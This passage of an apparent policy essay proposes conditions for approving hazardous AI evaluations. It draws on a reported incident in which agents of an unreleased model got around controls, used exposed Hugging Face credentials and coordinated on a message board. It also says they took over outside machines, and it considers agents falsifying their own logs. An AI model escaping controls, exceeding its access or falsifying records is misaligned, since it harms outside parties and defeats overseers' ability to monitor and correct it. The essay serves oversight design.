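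OpenAI's own compliance plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is also ambiguous. It applies its risk process to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The model that led the July attack was unreleased, but it did get around controls. An evaluation programme shouldn't wait for the courts to settle how broad the exemption is, because a broad one would leave hazardous tests of unreleased models with the least outside scrutiny.

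### Conditions for approving a hazardous run

The failures in the July incident suggest conditions that a committee should require before it approves such a test. These conditions are inferences, and no programme is publicly known to apply all of them.

Staff should list the outside parties at risk by name, because naming specific companies makes staff think about where agents might go and why. An entry such as "the internet" is too vague to be useful. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, while looking for material related to their tasks. If staff had searched earlier logs, they might therefore have listed Hugging Face. The list should also include the makers of software the test environment depends on, and anyone who hosts related test materials.

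The committee should limit the scale of the run and increase it in stages. Tens of thousands of agents are hard to watch, and they can achieve things together that a single agent can't. A small pilot may reveal the same tendencies. If a share *q* of agents would misbehave, and each does so independently, the chance that a pilot with *k* agents includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

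OpenAI hasn't given the exact number of agents. If there were 40,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were 3% of the total, and a pilot with 100 agents would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one that used it. That estimate is optimistic, because agents influenced each other and many joined a board that others had already set up. Somebody would also have had to read the logs to notice. Still, running 100 agents for a day would have been a small effort compared with dealing with what followed.

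At the pilot stage, staff should also check which tasks are impossible. They might keep some on purpose to see how a model behaves when it can't succeed, but they should give agents a way to report that a task can't be done.

Stopping conditions have to be specific enough for a tired person to apply at night. For a hacking test, the run should stop if an agent contacts any machine outside the test, uses a real person's credentials, gains administrator access to the test's own infrastructure, or communicates with an agent that is supposed to be isolated from it. Where possible, the stop should be automatic. Restarting should require approval from the committee or a member it has named. These rules would have ended the run on 27 June at the latest and required an outside opinion before the restart on 7 July. They would also cause some unnecessary stops, which seems acceptable for this small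 class of tests.

The programme needs an incident contact reachable at any hour who can order a halt. It should also tell the listed parties, in confidence, whom to call and how to recognise traffic from its systems. Hugging Face later found the name of an OpenAI server in its records of the attack. If Hugging Face had already been given a list of such names and a phone number, the two companies might have worked out what was happening several days earlier.

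Finally, staff should have a duty to report any breach of the conditions to the committee within 24 hours, even if it hurt nobody, and to tell an affected party as soon as they have reason to suspect involvement. The committee could then decide when to tell the public. A duty that covered only confirmed damage would not have required a report until 20 July.

### Whether part-time outsiders can supervise a fast test

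One objection is that a committee of part-time outsiders can't supervise anything this fast. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of machines. Three specialists later spent six days on the records with a lot of AI help, and still couldn't read most of them.

The committee doesn't have to follow a run live if it has set the stopping conditions in advance. The most important decisions in this case were also fairly slow. Two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the main attack, and staff took two days to decide how to resume after the service failed. A committee member could have joined a phone call in either period.

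This reply is convincing for dangers that people have anticipated. It is weaker for surprises, because few people would have listed "agents set up a message board" as a stopping condition before it happened. A general rule, such as stopping for any unexplained contact between systems that should be separate, covers some of these cases but leaves more to the judgement of whoever is on duty.

Rules also depend on monitoring that works. OpenAI's security tools never identified the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so a rule against contacting outside machines might not have triggered in time. Before approving the run, a committee could ask staff to stage a harmless breakout without warning the monitoring team and time how long the halt takes. The drill should include the case where an agent has falsified its own log, so that the alarm has to come from a record the agent can't change.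 If nobody notices the staged breakout, the committee should refuse the test until the monitoring team catches one in a later drill.
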